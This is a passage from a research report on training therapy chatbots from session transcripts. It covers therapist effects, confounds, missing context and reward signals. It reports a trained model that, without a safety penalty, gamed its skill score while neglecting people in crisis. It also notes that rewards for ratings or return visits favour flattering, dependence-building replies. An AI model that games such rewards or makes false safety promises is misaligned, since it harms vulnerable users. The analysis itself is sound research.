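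Therapists also find it hard to tell which of their current clients are getting worse. In 2005 the psychologist Corinne Hannan and colleagues asked therapists at a university counselling centre to predict which of 550 clients would leave therapy worse than they had arrived. The researchers told the therapists to expect a rate of about 8%, but the therapists named only three clients. Forty got worse, including one of those three. A simple statistical rule based on clients' questionnaire scores identified most of the 40, though it also raised many false alarms. Someone who has only the transcript may not do much better than these therapists, who had met the clients in person.

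Expert ratings of therapists have shown little relation to clients' improvement, even though the raters listen to the sessions themselves. Raters usually score adherence, meaning how closely a therapist follows a method, and competence, meaning how skilfully the therapist applies it. In 2010, Christian Webb and colleagues combined 36 studies of such ratings. The average correlation with clients' improvement was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed reliably from zero. A correlation of 0.07 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in outcomes.

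Later studies also mostly find little link between adherence and outcomes. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of therapy for children and adolescents in which adherence explained less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (2024), adherence ratings from clients, therapists and independent observers had at most a negligible link with improvement, as did competence ratings. The therapists in that study still seemed to differ in their results, with an estimated therapist effect of 17% on the PHQ-9 and a plausible range of 7% to 36%.

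Skill may still matter despite these weak correlations. Trials tend to select and train therapists so that all of them are fairly competent, which leaves little variation for ratings to measure. A therapist may also follow the manual more closely with a client who isn't improving, which would make adherence look useless or even harmful. Still, a developer can't assume that the client in a session with a high fidelity score got better.

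Tests of social skill have produced the most encouraging results. Timothy Anderson, a psychologist at Ohio University, and colleagues show therapists short videos of difficult clients, such as someone who is angry with the therapist, and record the therapists' replies. Raters then score the replies for several qualities, including warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and the ability to convey hope. According to *Healing in a Social Context*, a review, this research was the first in which skills measured outside therapy predicted therapists' results.

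Anderson, Crowley and colleagues tested the idea further in a randomised trial, *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status*. Some of their 23 therapists were doctoral students in clinical psychology, and others were studying unrelated subjects and had no training in therapy. Clients did better with therapists who had scored well on the videos, while training made no clear difference. Since each therapist saw only about two clients, this is weak evidence that training doesn't matter. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, an American professional body, describes another study in which the skills of students arriving at graduate school predicted how well they later helped clients.

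A much larger preregistered study has since cast doubt on these findings. *Multimodal Assessments of Therapist Characteristics Are Largely Unrelated to Patient Outcomes* (2026) tested 38 possible predictors in 97 North American therapists with 6,152 clients. Hardly any predicted how much clients improved. The most robust result was that therapists' skill on an interpersonal task predicted whether clients came back after the first session. The therapists' results differed little in this sample, so even a good predictor would have been hard to detect.

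Another promising idea, from an analysis of 17 therapists, was that better therapists spend more time deliberately practising their skills, but Janse and colleagues report that they could not replicate this finding. For now, the most reliable way to tell whether a therapist gets good results is to measure many clients' progress and compare it with that of similar clients elsewhere. Most transcript collections don't include these measurements. Whether a transcript could show what helped in a session is a separate question, because a therapist with unremarkable ratings may still say useful things.

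### How many clients get better, and how many get worse?

Most therapists help most of their clients, so they differ mainly in how much they help. About 75% of people who start therapy in clinical trials show some benefit, according to a review cited by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. Some of them would have improved without therapy, so comparisons with control groups matter more than the 75% figure.

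The average benefit of 0.72 standard deviations for depression comes from such comparisons, but it varies widely between studies. Replication Index reports a standard deviation of 0.60 for the true effects. If these effects follow a bell curve, therapy would do worse than the comparison condition in about 12% of settings. The average may also be too high, since trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

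A minority of clients get worse during therapy. Researchers usually count a client as worse if their score worsens by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. By this kind of test, 7% of the clients in Hannan's study deteriorated, and estimates for adults in routine care usually fall between 5% and 10%. Ehlers and colleagues tracked the symptoms of people with PTSD in London, including those who dropped out. Only 1.2% of them deteriorated, and 79% reliably improved.

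Clients can get worse during therapy without therapy being the cause. In 2018, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed trials of therapy for depression and found a median deterioration rate of 4% with therapy and 11% in control groups. Therapy therefore seems to prevent more deterioration than it causes. But only a small fraction of trials reported these figures, and researchers in routine services often lack a final score for the people who did badly. In Janse and colleagues' study, the average therapist had no usable before-and-after scores for 38% of clients, and therapists who referred more clients elsewhere had more scores missing.

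*Predicting treatment success and failure* (2025) reports that the chance of therapy failing or ending early varies significantly between therapists. It also reports that clients of the top quarter of therapists had improved as much by the second session as clients of the bottom quarter had by the tenth. This comparison, too, probably overstates how good the top group is, because some therapists are in it partly by luck.

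Unless developers remove them, transcripts from clients who got worse will be part of the training data. In a collection covering 1,000 courses of therapy, a deterioration rate of 7% would mean about 70 in which the client got worse. Some of the therapists' replies in those sessions would be good ones, given to clients who got worse for other reasons, and some would have contributed to the deterioration.

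### Good with whom, and at what?

A single average also hides differences within a therapist's own caseload. Janse and colleagues compared therapists on symptom change, dropout, referrals, length of treatment and client satisfaction. The measures were only weakly related, so the therapists whose clients improved most did not necessarily have the most satisfied clients or the fewest dropouts. Users' ratings of a chatbot could similarly mislead developers about whether users are improving.

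Some therapists do better with one method than another. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* pooled data from depression trials and found that some therapists got better results with CBT and others with psychodynamic therapy. Therapists may also be better at treating depression than problem drinking, or the reverse.

A therapist's results can also differ by clients' ethnicity. Johns and colleagues review a study of 45 American university counselling services in which white clients and clients from ethnic minorities improved by similar amounts overall, but some therapists did better with minority clients and others with white clients. A model that learned only from therapists who did better with white clients might reproduce whatever they did less well with minority clients, and an overall outcome score would not show this.

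In the English data, clients who were unemployed or not white improved less on average than other clients with similar starting scores. Unemployment was a particular disadvantage for those who began with more severe depression, which would include the woman in the car. Saxon and colleagues adjusted for these differences so that they could compare therapists fairly.

Measuring how well a therapist does with minority clients takes far more data than measuring how well the therapist does overall. About 90% of the clients in the English study were white, so a therapist with a typical caseload of 66 would have seen only six or seven who were not. With so few clients, one or two unusually good or bad outcomes could greatly change the result.

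## Do the words of a session show what helped?

The words of a session show only a little of what helped. Developers can't easily tell which therapists get good results, but they could look for the remarks that help clients and teach a model to make those. Researchers have searched more than a million conversations for such remarks and mostly found weak links between what therapists say and how clients fare. Some of these links are misleading, because good therapists change what they say according to how the client is doing.

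### Which remarks go with improvement?

ieso, the British service where clients and therapists type to each other, has unusually good data for this question, because its clients fill in questionnaires on depression and anxiety before every session. Ewbank and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, studied about 90,000 hours of its therapy. A psychologist labelled nearly 300 sessions by hand, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, and a model learned from these labels to sort the rest. Clients were more likely to improve, by more than measurement error could explain, when their therapists used more of CBT's methods for bringing about change. They were less likely to improve when more of the conversation had nothing to do with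 therapy.

These results fit the theory behind CBT, but some of the links could arise because recovery affects what is said in a session. According to IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, the researchers also compared outcomes with the amount of praise, talk about changes the client had noticed, and planning for the future. A client who is recovering gives her therapist more to praise and more change to discuss. If that is why praise goes with recovery, a chatbot that praises everyone will not help them recover. Ewbank and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure long-term improvement and that other facts about the clients probably affected the results.

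Clients' words also correlate with outcomes. *Understanding the relationship between patient language and outcomes* (2020) applied a similar method to about 34,000 people in typed CBT. It found that people who talked more about changing, or explored their own situation more, were more likely to improve, while those who argued against change were less likely to. A model that imitates therapists does not learn to produce these client statements, but it may learn to prompt them.

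The content of Talkspace's messages was much more closely related to clients' satisfaction and engagement than to whether they became less depressed. In *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, researchers measured therapists' techniques and the topics of conversation. Together, these had a correlation of 0.46 with satisfaction and 0.43 with engagement, but only 0.13 with the change in depression scores. Squaring these figures shows that the content accounted for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction, 18% in engagement and less than 2% in the change in depression scores.

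Studies that code ordinary sessions by hand tend to be very small. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, found only ten such studies that compared therapists' statements in verbatim transcripts with symptoms or the working alliance. Together they covered 121 patients, and no two used the same coding scheme. Supportive and exploratory statements were generally associated with improvement, and controlling or challenging ones with worse results. Interpretations, in which a therapist suggests a meaning the client hasn't seen, were associated with worse results in a study of emotion-focused therapy and better results in a study of psychoanalysis.

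The larger studies in the review also tended to report weaker correlations. A study of six patients reported correlations of about 0.8 for skills such as asking questions and reflecting feelings. A study with a sample of 30 reported about 0.4, and the largest, with 40 patients, reported 0.09 to 0.17. The studies measured different kinds of statement, but selective publication may again have inflated the small studies' results.

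Crisis services have far more conversations but know less about what happened to the people afterwards. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) studied 80,885 conversations from a free text-message counselling service. The service asked texters afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse, and got an answer for 19% of the conversations. The researchers then compared the 40 most successful counsellors with the 40 least successful, at moments when texters had just explained their problem in nearly the same words.

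The successful counsellors wrote longer replies, averaging about 16 words instead of 12. They were three times as likely to check that they had understood, with phrases such as "that sounds like". They also used fewer stock responses and moved on sooner to solving the problem. However, counsellors' words only modestly predicted how a conversation would turn out. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model given the counsellor's side of the first 80% of a conversation scored 0.65. Adding the texter's side raised the score to 0.71.

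*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a much shorter interval, from a therapist's remark to the client's next turn. Language models scored the Alexander Street sessions for therapists' empathy and exploratory questions, for rapport, and for clients' openness and emotions. When either empathy or exploration was one standard deviation higher, the client's next turn was about 0.09 standard deviations more open. Empathy was also associated with more sadness, fear and anxiety (0.12) and slightly less enjoyment. Rapport in the previous session was not associated with how much clients disclosed.

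Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the clients recovered, so the extra sadness could be good or bad. It may well be good, since in one study that Kadur and colleagues reviewed, patients in cognitive therapy who went through temporary instability improved more in the end. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for cheering people up by their next message might therefore train it to avoid empathy.

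The extra sadness may also have come before the therapist's empathy. Chen and colleagues adjusted for earlier rapport and the number of sessions, but not for the client's mood just before the therapist spoke. Therapists probably offer empathy when a client is already sad, and a client who is sad in one turn is usually still sad in the next.

### How can a helpful remark look harmful?

Psychologists call this kind of adjustment responsiveness. In *Responsiveness in psychotherapy*, Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) describe how therapists adjust to the client when they choose a treatment, when they plan a session and even partway through a sentence. Stiles and colleagues warn that this may make studies untrustworthy if researchers assume that more of a good technique should bring more improvement.

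Suppose therapists treat 200 people for depression, half of whom have it severely. With some clients, the therapists plan in detail how to get through the worst hour of the day. This technique helps clients whether or not their depression is severe, but the therapists use it mostly with the severely depressed clients, who need it most.

| Clients | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 32 of 80 recover (40%) | 5 of 20 recover (25%) |
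| Mild depression | 16 of 20 recover (80%) | 56 of 80 recover (70%) |
| Everyone | 48 of 100 recover (48%) | 61 of 100 recover (61%) |

The technique raises the chance of recovery by 15 percentage points in severe depression and by 10 in mild depression. But comparing only the totals makes it appear to lower the chance by 13 points, because 80 of the 100 people who received it were severely depressed to begin with.

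A researcher who knew how depressed each client was could partly fix this by comparing clients who were similarly depressed. But therapists also respond to things that nobody writes down, such as a look of panic when a subject comes up, and the researcher can't adjust for those with questionnaire scores.

A very skilled therapist could even make an essential technique look irrelevant. Suppose that client $i$ needs $n_i$ reassuring remarks in a session and gets $x_i$, and that she improves by

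$$y_i = 6 - |n_i - x_i|$$

points on a depression scale. One client needs two such remarks, another five and a third eight. If the therapist judges all three correctly, they all improve by 6 points, and the number of reassuring remarks has no link with improvement. But if the therapist stopped reassuring people, the third client would get 2 points worse.

Real sessions show signs of responsiveness. In one study that Kadur and colleagues reviewed, therapists were more supportive in sessions where the alliance was weak. Someone unaware of responsiveness might conclude from those transcripts that support damages the alliance.

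In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) used software to rate 845,953 statements by 48 therapists in 2,974 sessions at a university counselling centre. Clients improved more if their therapist generally asked more open questions and reflected back more of what clients said. But among clients of the same therapist, those who got more questions and reflections did not improve more. Perhaps each therapist gave extra attention to whoever was struggling. Or perhaps questions and reflections do little themselves and are just more common among therapists who are good in other ways. The software also rated therapists as less empathic with clients who had started with worse symptoms, so clients clearly had some influence on the ratings.

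In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) tried to separate counsellors' habits from their circumstances. In their example, counsellors say "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them. The phrase correlates with good conversations, but telling counsellors to use it more often would not improve their conversations.

The study used the records of 4,861 counsellors at Crisis Text Line. It measured each counsellor's habits in half of their conversations and their results in the other half, so that one easy texter could not influence both. It compared counsellors only with others on the same shift, because the service assigns texters at random within a shift but the mix of problems changes over the day. Suicidal thoughts, for example, come up in 28% of morning conversations and 22% of afternoon ones.

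Several apparent effects then shrank or disappeared. Counsellors who used more positive language had better results, but largely because of whom they were talking to. Long conversations seemed more successful mainly because conversations are cut short when the texter stops replying. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words were still associated with better ratings. The link with echoing is uncertain, though, because Althoff and colleagues found that successful counsellors' first replies resembled the texter's message less. A model using the habits that Zhang and colleagues measured could pick the better-rated of two counsellors 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

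This study can help a service decide which counsellors should take more conversations. It doesn't show that other counsellors would do better by copying their habits, and the researchers say that training people raises further difficulties. It also doesn't show that a model would do better if it were trained to copy those habits. A counsellor who writes long messages may do well because they are unusually patient, but a chatbot can write long messages without being patient.

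Responsiveness is mainly a problem for developers who use correlations with outcomes to decide which remarks to reward. Ordinary fine-tuning avoids part of this problem because the model learns what therapists say at a given point in a conversation. If a client's words show how depressed she is, the model can learn to plan the worst hour with severely depressed people and not with others, without data on who recovered. But it can learn this only if the transcript shows the therapist's reason for the remark.

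### What does a transcript leave out?

Valentin Tablan, a scientist at ieso, told IEEE EMBS that the company has "the full record of the intervention". Transcripts of typed therapy like ieso's contain nearly everything the client and therapist exchanged, but they leave out what the therapist was thinking. Transcripts of spoken sessions are much less complete.

The woman who sat in her car outside her sister's party laughs when she says she has now managed to fail at a party as well. The transcript doesn't show whether the laugh was bitter or relieved, whether she looked close to tears, or how long the therapist waited before answering. The therapist may remember from an earlier session that the sister was once out of work herself. A supervisor may have suggested a few days before that the therapist stop reassuring this client and start testing her predictions.

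All of this could have influenced the therapist's question, "What do you think your sister would have said, if you'd told her?" A model's input contains only the question and the few lines before it. The transcript also ends with the session, so it doesn't record whether the woman rang her sister that evening or cancelled her next appointment.

Earlier sessions are also often missing, either because transcribing them cost too much or because developers split the transcripts into short segments, as ChatCounselor's did.

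In some online treatments, most of the therapy happens outside the conversation. *Good job!*, a study of therapists' messages to depressed teenagers, describes an earlier trial of internet-based CBT for bulimia. About 95% of the therapists' messages in that trial contained support or encouragement, but only 15% dealt with specific thoughts or feelings and suggested what to do. The clients were also working through CBT material online, and the messages may have been meant mainly to keep them going. A model trained only on those messages would learn to encourage people through a course without providing the course itself.

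A model can copy a therapist's remark without learning the reason for it. Suppose that 100 sessions reach the same point in nearly the same words. In 70 of them, the therapist knows from earlier sessions that the client's sister is kind, and asks what she would have said. In the other 30, the therapist knows that the sister is harsh, and says something else. A model trained only on these 100 sessions, without the earlier ones, will learn to ask the question about 70% of the time, whatever the sister is like. Among 100 similar new clients, it would put the question to about 21 of the 30 with harsh sisters, asking them to imagine sympathy that their sisters would never have given.

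In symbols, the model learns

$$p(r \mid h) = \sum_z p(r \mid h, z)\, p(z \mid h)$$

where $r$ is the reply, $h$ is the visible conversation and $z$ is whatever only the therapist knows. The therapist acts on the actual $z$, while the model learns an average over all the possible ones.

A sensible stranger would first ask what the sister is like. But the therapists in these sessions already know, so the model gets no examples of the question. An early version of Therabot blamed mothers nobody had mentioned, which may have been an extreme case of copying a remark without the reasons behind it.

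Developers would also struggle to write instructions that supply the reasons missing from the transcripts. *Interpersonal Competencies*, a paper on therapists' social skills, notes that research has not addressed how skilled therapists choose when and how to express empathy.

### What changes when a machine is speaking?

Therapists plan their remarks around a session of about 50 minutes. They can raise a painful subject early, give the client time to recover, and agree on something to try during the week. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020) reports that a Crisis Text Line conversation averages 25 messages of 24 to 29 words. That is about a tenth as many words as in the spoken sessions that Miner and colleagues transcribed. Someone who opens a chatbot at three in the morning may stop after two messages, so a question that is safe in a therapy session with half an hour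 left could leave her upset and alone.

The gap between sessions is useful too, because clients use it to try things out. A woman who can ask a chatbot for reassurance whenever she is anxious may never learn that she can manage without it. But quick replies could make some techniques easier. *Good job!* mentions a concern that therapists may find it hard to lead a client to her own conclusions through questions when messages are infrequent. A chatbot answers at once, so it can ask the next question while the client is still thinking about the last.

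The relationship between client and therapist, or alliance, seems to predict outcomes about as well online as in person. In a meta-analysis of 295 studies, Flückiger and colleagues (2018) found that its correlation with outcomes was 0.278 in face-to-face therapy and 0.275 in internet-based therapy. Part of this link may arise because clients who are already improving think better of their therapists. The studies also don't show whether the alliance works the same way with a machine. Encouragingly, users in the Therabot trial rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as clients usually rate theirs with human therapists, but the trial did not test whether particular remarks had the same effect coming from a chatbot.

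A chatbot trained on transcripts can learn to say things that are true only when a therapist says them. A therapist who says "I was thinking about what you told me last week" shows the client that she mattered to someone between sessions. A chatbot that says the same thing is making it up, and a user who realises this may trust it less.

The difference is most serious in a crisis. Althoff and colleagues found that successful counsellors were more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts in their first replies (13.5% compared with 10.3%). A chatbot can easily learn to ask, but if the client says yes, a therapist can see her the next morning, involve her family or call an ambulance, and has professional and sometimes legal duties to act. "I'm going to make sure you're safe tonight" is useful from a therapist because the therapist can act on it. A chatbot that copies the sentence makes a promise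 that perhaps nobody will keep. Transcripts can't give a model the ability to act, so developers have to arrange human help separately, as the Therabot trial did.

### Can a model infer what is missing?

Language models may work out much of the missing context. They learn from textbooks and published case histories before anyone fine-tunes them on therapy, so they may recognise why a therapist tests a client's prediction at a particular moment. The experiments on anonymity showed that models can infer a lot about a speaker from indirect clues.

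Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from therapy itself. They compared the language models' scores, which were based on text alone, with those of psychology students they had trained to rate the same kinds of passage. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the students was 0.81 for rapport and 0.78 for disclosure, while the students' agreement with each other was 0.72 and 0.75.

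However, the students also worked from the text alone, so their agreement with the models shows only that a model can read a transcript about as well as an attentive student. Both could still have misjudged how the client felt. Agreement was lower for depression, at 0.66. The researchers say this is because complex emotions are hard to judge without tone or expression. They also note that outside observers and clients often disagree about how good the relationship is.

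A model can best infer the things that affect what people say in the session. If a client's answers become short after a question, a model may correctly infer that the question hurt. But nothing in the six turns about the party shows whether the sister is kind, so even a better model would have to guess.

A chatbot in use can ask the user for missing context, which a model can't do when it is trained on old transcripts. It can also keep everything a user has told it, while a human therapist forgets some of it. A developer could instruct the chatbot to find out how a user's sister usually takes bad news before asking the user to imagine her reply. This would supply some of the missing context, but the developer would have to know that the question about her reply depends on it.

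## Can choosing or rating transcripts improve what a model learns?

Choosing or rating transcripts changes what a model learns, and some models trained this way score much better on scales of counselling skill, but nobody has yet shown that their users get better. Training only on transcripts from the therapists with the best results would probably bring a modest gain. The easier ways of choosing good replies all select for something other than recovery.

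### How filtering and weighting work

Plain fine-tuning reproduces the mix of replies in its data. Suppose 100 therapists in the data face moments like the one when the woman in the car says she has failed at a party as well. If 60 reassure the client and 40 ask a question that tests her prediction, the model will reassure people about 60% of the time in such moments.

A developer who prefers the question can give each example a weight, $w_i$, and train the model to maximise

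$$\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(r_i \mid h_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the therapist's reply and $h_i$ the conversation before it. If each question has a weight of 3 and each reassurance a weight of 1, the 40 questions count as 120 examples against 60, and the model will ask about two-thirds of the time. Filtering is the extreme case, in which every weight is 1 or 0. Removing all 60 reassurances would teach the model never to reassure anyone at such a moment, which would be a mistake if some clients need it.

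In practice, developers often filter whole sessions. *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) used AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing, but kept only the 110 sessions that AnnoMI's makers had labelled high quality and dropped the 23 labelled low quality. Counsellors in the high-quality sessions reflected back what the client had said 1.28 times for every question they asked, compared with 0.34 times in the low-quality ones. Ordinary sessions would be much harder to sort, because this contrast is unusually sharp: AnnoMI's transcripts come from videos that demonstrate good and bad counselling.

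Transcripts leave out what the counsellor was thinking, so Yang and colleagues also tried to reconstruct it. For each of 2,322 replies, they had a language model write what the counsellor might have been thinking, usually in several versions. They then trained a small model to produce such thoughts as input for a larger model, which writes the reply. Experts checked a sample of the reconstructed thoughts and judged them right a little over 70% of the time.

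In conversations with simulated clients, GPT-4o on its own made 0.28 reflections per question. Telling it to choose a strategy first raised this to 0.32, and a more elaborate system of instructions raised it to 0.76. With the small model's thoughts, GPT-4o reached 1.17, close to the good human sessions. Training the small model on selected transcripts therefore seems to have added something that the instructions didn't. But Yang and colleagues did not train a version on all 133 sessions, so their results don't show how much the selection contributed.

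Filters that suit machine-written sessions may be too strict for human ones. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o score their synthetic dialogues on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which rates each CBT skill from 0 to 6, and discarded any dialogue that scored 4 or below on even one skill. About 68% of the dialogues passed. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, 29 Swedish therapists did role-plays with a trained actor and averaged 40.5 points on a 12-item version of the scale, or about 3.4 per skill, which was above the competence threshold of 36 points. Unless GPT-4o gives higher scores than human raters do, Lee and colleagues' filter would discard nearly all of these therapists' sessions.

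### How much would copying the best therapists add?

Selecting therapists by their clients' outcomes is more direct, because developers want a model that helps people recover. No study appears to have trained a model this way, so the estimate that follows is this report's own calculation.

It starts from the usual therapist effect of 5%. If each therapist has $n$ clients with outcome scores, the share of the variation in therapists' averages that reflects real differences between them is

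$$\frac{0.05\,n}{1 + 0.05\,(n-1)}$$

This reliability is about 0.51 for 20 clients and 0.72 for 50. Suppose a developer measures 50 clients per therapist and trains only on the top quarter of therapists. Their clients should on average do better than other therapists' clients, by an amount that depends on three numbers:

$$1.27 \times \sqrt{0.05} \times \sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.24$$

On a bell curve, members of the top quarter average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.27 by the standard deviation between therapists (√0.05), and by √0.72 to allow for therapists who reach the top quarter partly by luck, gives a gain of 0.24 standard deviations of client outcome over the average therapist. In the English data from Saxon and colleagues, that would be about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9.

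| Therapist effect | Clients measured per therapist | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in PHQ-9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 7 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

All four rows depend on generous assumptions. They assume that the therapists being compared had similar clients, and that a model trained on all the therapists' transcripts would do as well as the average therapist. Most importantly, they assume that everything that makes the best therapists better is in their words, and that those words work just as well when a chatbot uses them. If only a third of the advantage carries over, the gain in the first row shrinks to half a point on the PHQ-9.

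Fifty clients per therapist would also be hard to get. In the German research and training clinics described in *The Cooperative Revolution Reaches Clinical Psychology and Psychotherapy*, therapists treated an average of 6.7 patients during the study, and 95% of therapists treated fewer than 17. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because 43 of the 46 studies in the meta-analysis behind it had far too few therapists or patients, according to *Does the therapist matter?* The last row may be the most relevant to chatbots, because many of them offer something like the guided self-help that Ali and colleagues studied, where therapists differed about as little as in that row.

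Crisis services are better placed to select transcripts by outcome. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) studied more than 1.5 million conversations from Crisis Text Line, which assigns texters to counsellors at random. A language model scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 (for example, the texter left abruptly) to 5 (the texter felt calmer and supported). Counsellors' average scores over 25 conversations correlated at 0.45 with their averages over another 25.

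By the formula above, a correlation of 0.45 implies a counsellor effect of about 3%. Training on the top quarter of counsellors, with 50 conversations each, would then produce a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Nearly half of the service's counsellors have had more than 50 conversations, so this selection would be feasible. However, the score describes only how the conversation ended, and a texter who felt calmer then may have felt no better a few days later.

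Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the moments at which conversations went wrong. They trained a model to predict, after every message, how likely the texter was to leave abruptly, and looked for the counsellor's reply after which this risk rose most. The researchers could identify which counsellors had improved over the years slightly more accurately from changes in their replies at these moments than from changes at random moments (59% compared with 56%). A developer could use the same method to give less weight to replies that seem to drive people away, and keep the rest of the conversation. But the prediction could be wrong about any one reply, and some people leave for unrelated reasons, such as a friend arriving.

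### What else could a developer reward?

Most developers don't have 50 outcome scores per therapist, so they use other signals. These can mislead, as two possible replies to the woman in the car show. One is her therapist's question about what her sister would have said. The other is "You were brave to drive there at all. I'm always here if you want to talk."

Many clients would rate the second reply higher, because it is kind and doesn't require her to do anything. Ratings like these reward comfort and agreement. They can identify a therapist who is rude or doesn't listen, but they are a poor guide to recovery, as the Talkspace data suggested.

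The second reply also invites her to come back, so a reward for return visits would favour it too. Slingshot AI includes return visits in the reward for Ash. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) instead treats emotional reliance on a chatbot as a harm. The company tests new models for it and estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Rewarding return visits can also penalise success, since someone who has recovered may no longer need the app.

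Scores on a symptom questionnaire given before every session are harder to improve with kind words. But the questionnaire gives one score for a week in which the therapist may have made 200 replies, and events outside therapy, such as the client finding a job, may also affect that score. Rewarding every reply in a session that preceded an improvement would reward the clumsy ones too. It would also favour replies to clients who were easy to help, because therapists adjust their technique to how the client is doing. Averaging over thousands of clients reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove this bias.

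Fidelity scores would favour the therapist's question even if the sister is harsh and the question hurts, because testing a prediction is a standard part of CBT. Fidelity scales tend to reward whatever a rater can recognise in the transcript. On the scale used in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, for instance, a therapist who sets an agenda gets the point for doing so.

That study describes fidelity as a critical determinant of good outcomes, but Webb and colleagues found almost no link, and a newer review is only slightly more encouraging. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies and again found no significant link between adherence and outcomes. Competence had a correlation of 0.17 with outcomes, but only in studies that did not account for which clients shared a therapist.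 Measures that combined adherence and competence did somewhat better, at 0.15 to 0.23, though there were only seven such results. Even a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

Fidelity scores may be more useful for removing the worst sessions than for ranking the rest. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* reports that therapists' competence had no steady relationship with outcomes, although the most competent tenth had the best outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. A developer could therefore drop the sessions with the lowest scores and ignore small differences among the others.

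Language models can now do a rough version of this scoring. In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, two experts rated 30 real CBT sessions on 60 items and agreed well on the ten sessions they both rated (0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The best of three open models matched the experts' ratings with a balanced accuracy of 72%, where guessing would give 50%. It did best when it found the relevant passages before scoring and scored six items at a time. This seems accurate enough to flag sessions for a supervisor, but not to decide alone which therapist a chatbot should copy.

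Experts can also compare replies, and a reward model can learn from their choices. The experts would probably prefer the question about the sister, though they know only what the transcript contains about her. The reward model then adds its own mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested 16 reward models on PRMB, their collection of CBT replies. The models chose the counsellor's original reply over one with a deliberate fault 65 to 86% of the time. They chose it from a set that included four faulty replies only 40 to 73% of the time.

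Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets 86% of single comparisons right would get four independent ones all right only 55% of the time. The drop still matters, because training repeatedly uses the reward model to choose among several replies, and the chatbot also learns from the reward model's wrong choices. The reward models were better at detecting a therapist who judged or ignored the client than at detecting harm that builds up, such as a gradual loss of hope. The models that judged by written instructions did slightly better when given reference material on CBT. PRMB always counts the original counsellor's reply as the right answer, so it can't show whether a reward model would recognise a better one.

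### What happens when a model trains on the scores?

In the most thorough test so far, *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, hold nearly 18,000 short conversations with simulated patients. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored each conversation on nine CBT skills and subtracted a penalty for each of four safety failures, such as missing a crisis. The small model produced four conversations for each patient profile, and training made it more likely to write like the ones that scored best.

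Two clinicians trained in CBT rated 20 conversations from before the model was trained and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both clinicians were co-authors of the paper, but an outside clinician who rated 20 of the conversations found a similar gain. Huang and colleagues give an example on the project's website in which a patient wonders whether keeping everyone at a distance is making her lonelier. The untrained model tells her to take her time, while the trained one suggests that she sit with someone called Ivan for five minutes without talking, as an experiment for the week.

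The average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20, which is still high. The clinicians found that the trained model failed to address a crisis in about a fifth of the conversations. When Huang and colleagues removed the safety penalty, the model learned to score well on technique while neglecting people in danger. Its failure rate, as scored by the automatic judge, was 0.43, worse than before any training.

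Huang and colleagues also compared other ways of improving the same model, with the automatic judge scoring all of them.

| Method | Average skill score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.23 |
| Imitating therapists' replies in Alexander Street transcripts | 0.15 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse conversations | 0.34 |
| Better written instructions, with no training | 0.49 |
| Training on skill and safety scores | 0.59 |

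Training the model to imitate human CBT therapists made it worse, mainly because its scores for understanding and warmth fell sharply. It got slightly better at asking for feedback and at guiding clients to their own conclusions. The judge may undervalue short human replies, as the judges in Qi's study did, but the result is still a reason to be wary of plain fine-tuning on a collection of transcripts.

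Better instructions produced nearly three-quarters as much gain as training. The original instructions were just two sentences, so the model had a lot of room to improve. Larger general models also did well without this training. In a separate test with the same judge, GPT-5 scored 0.76.

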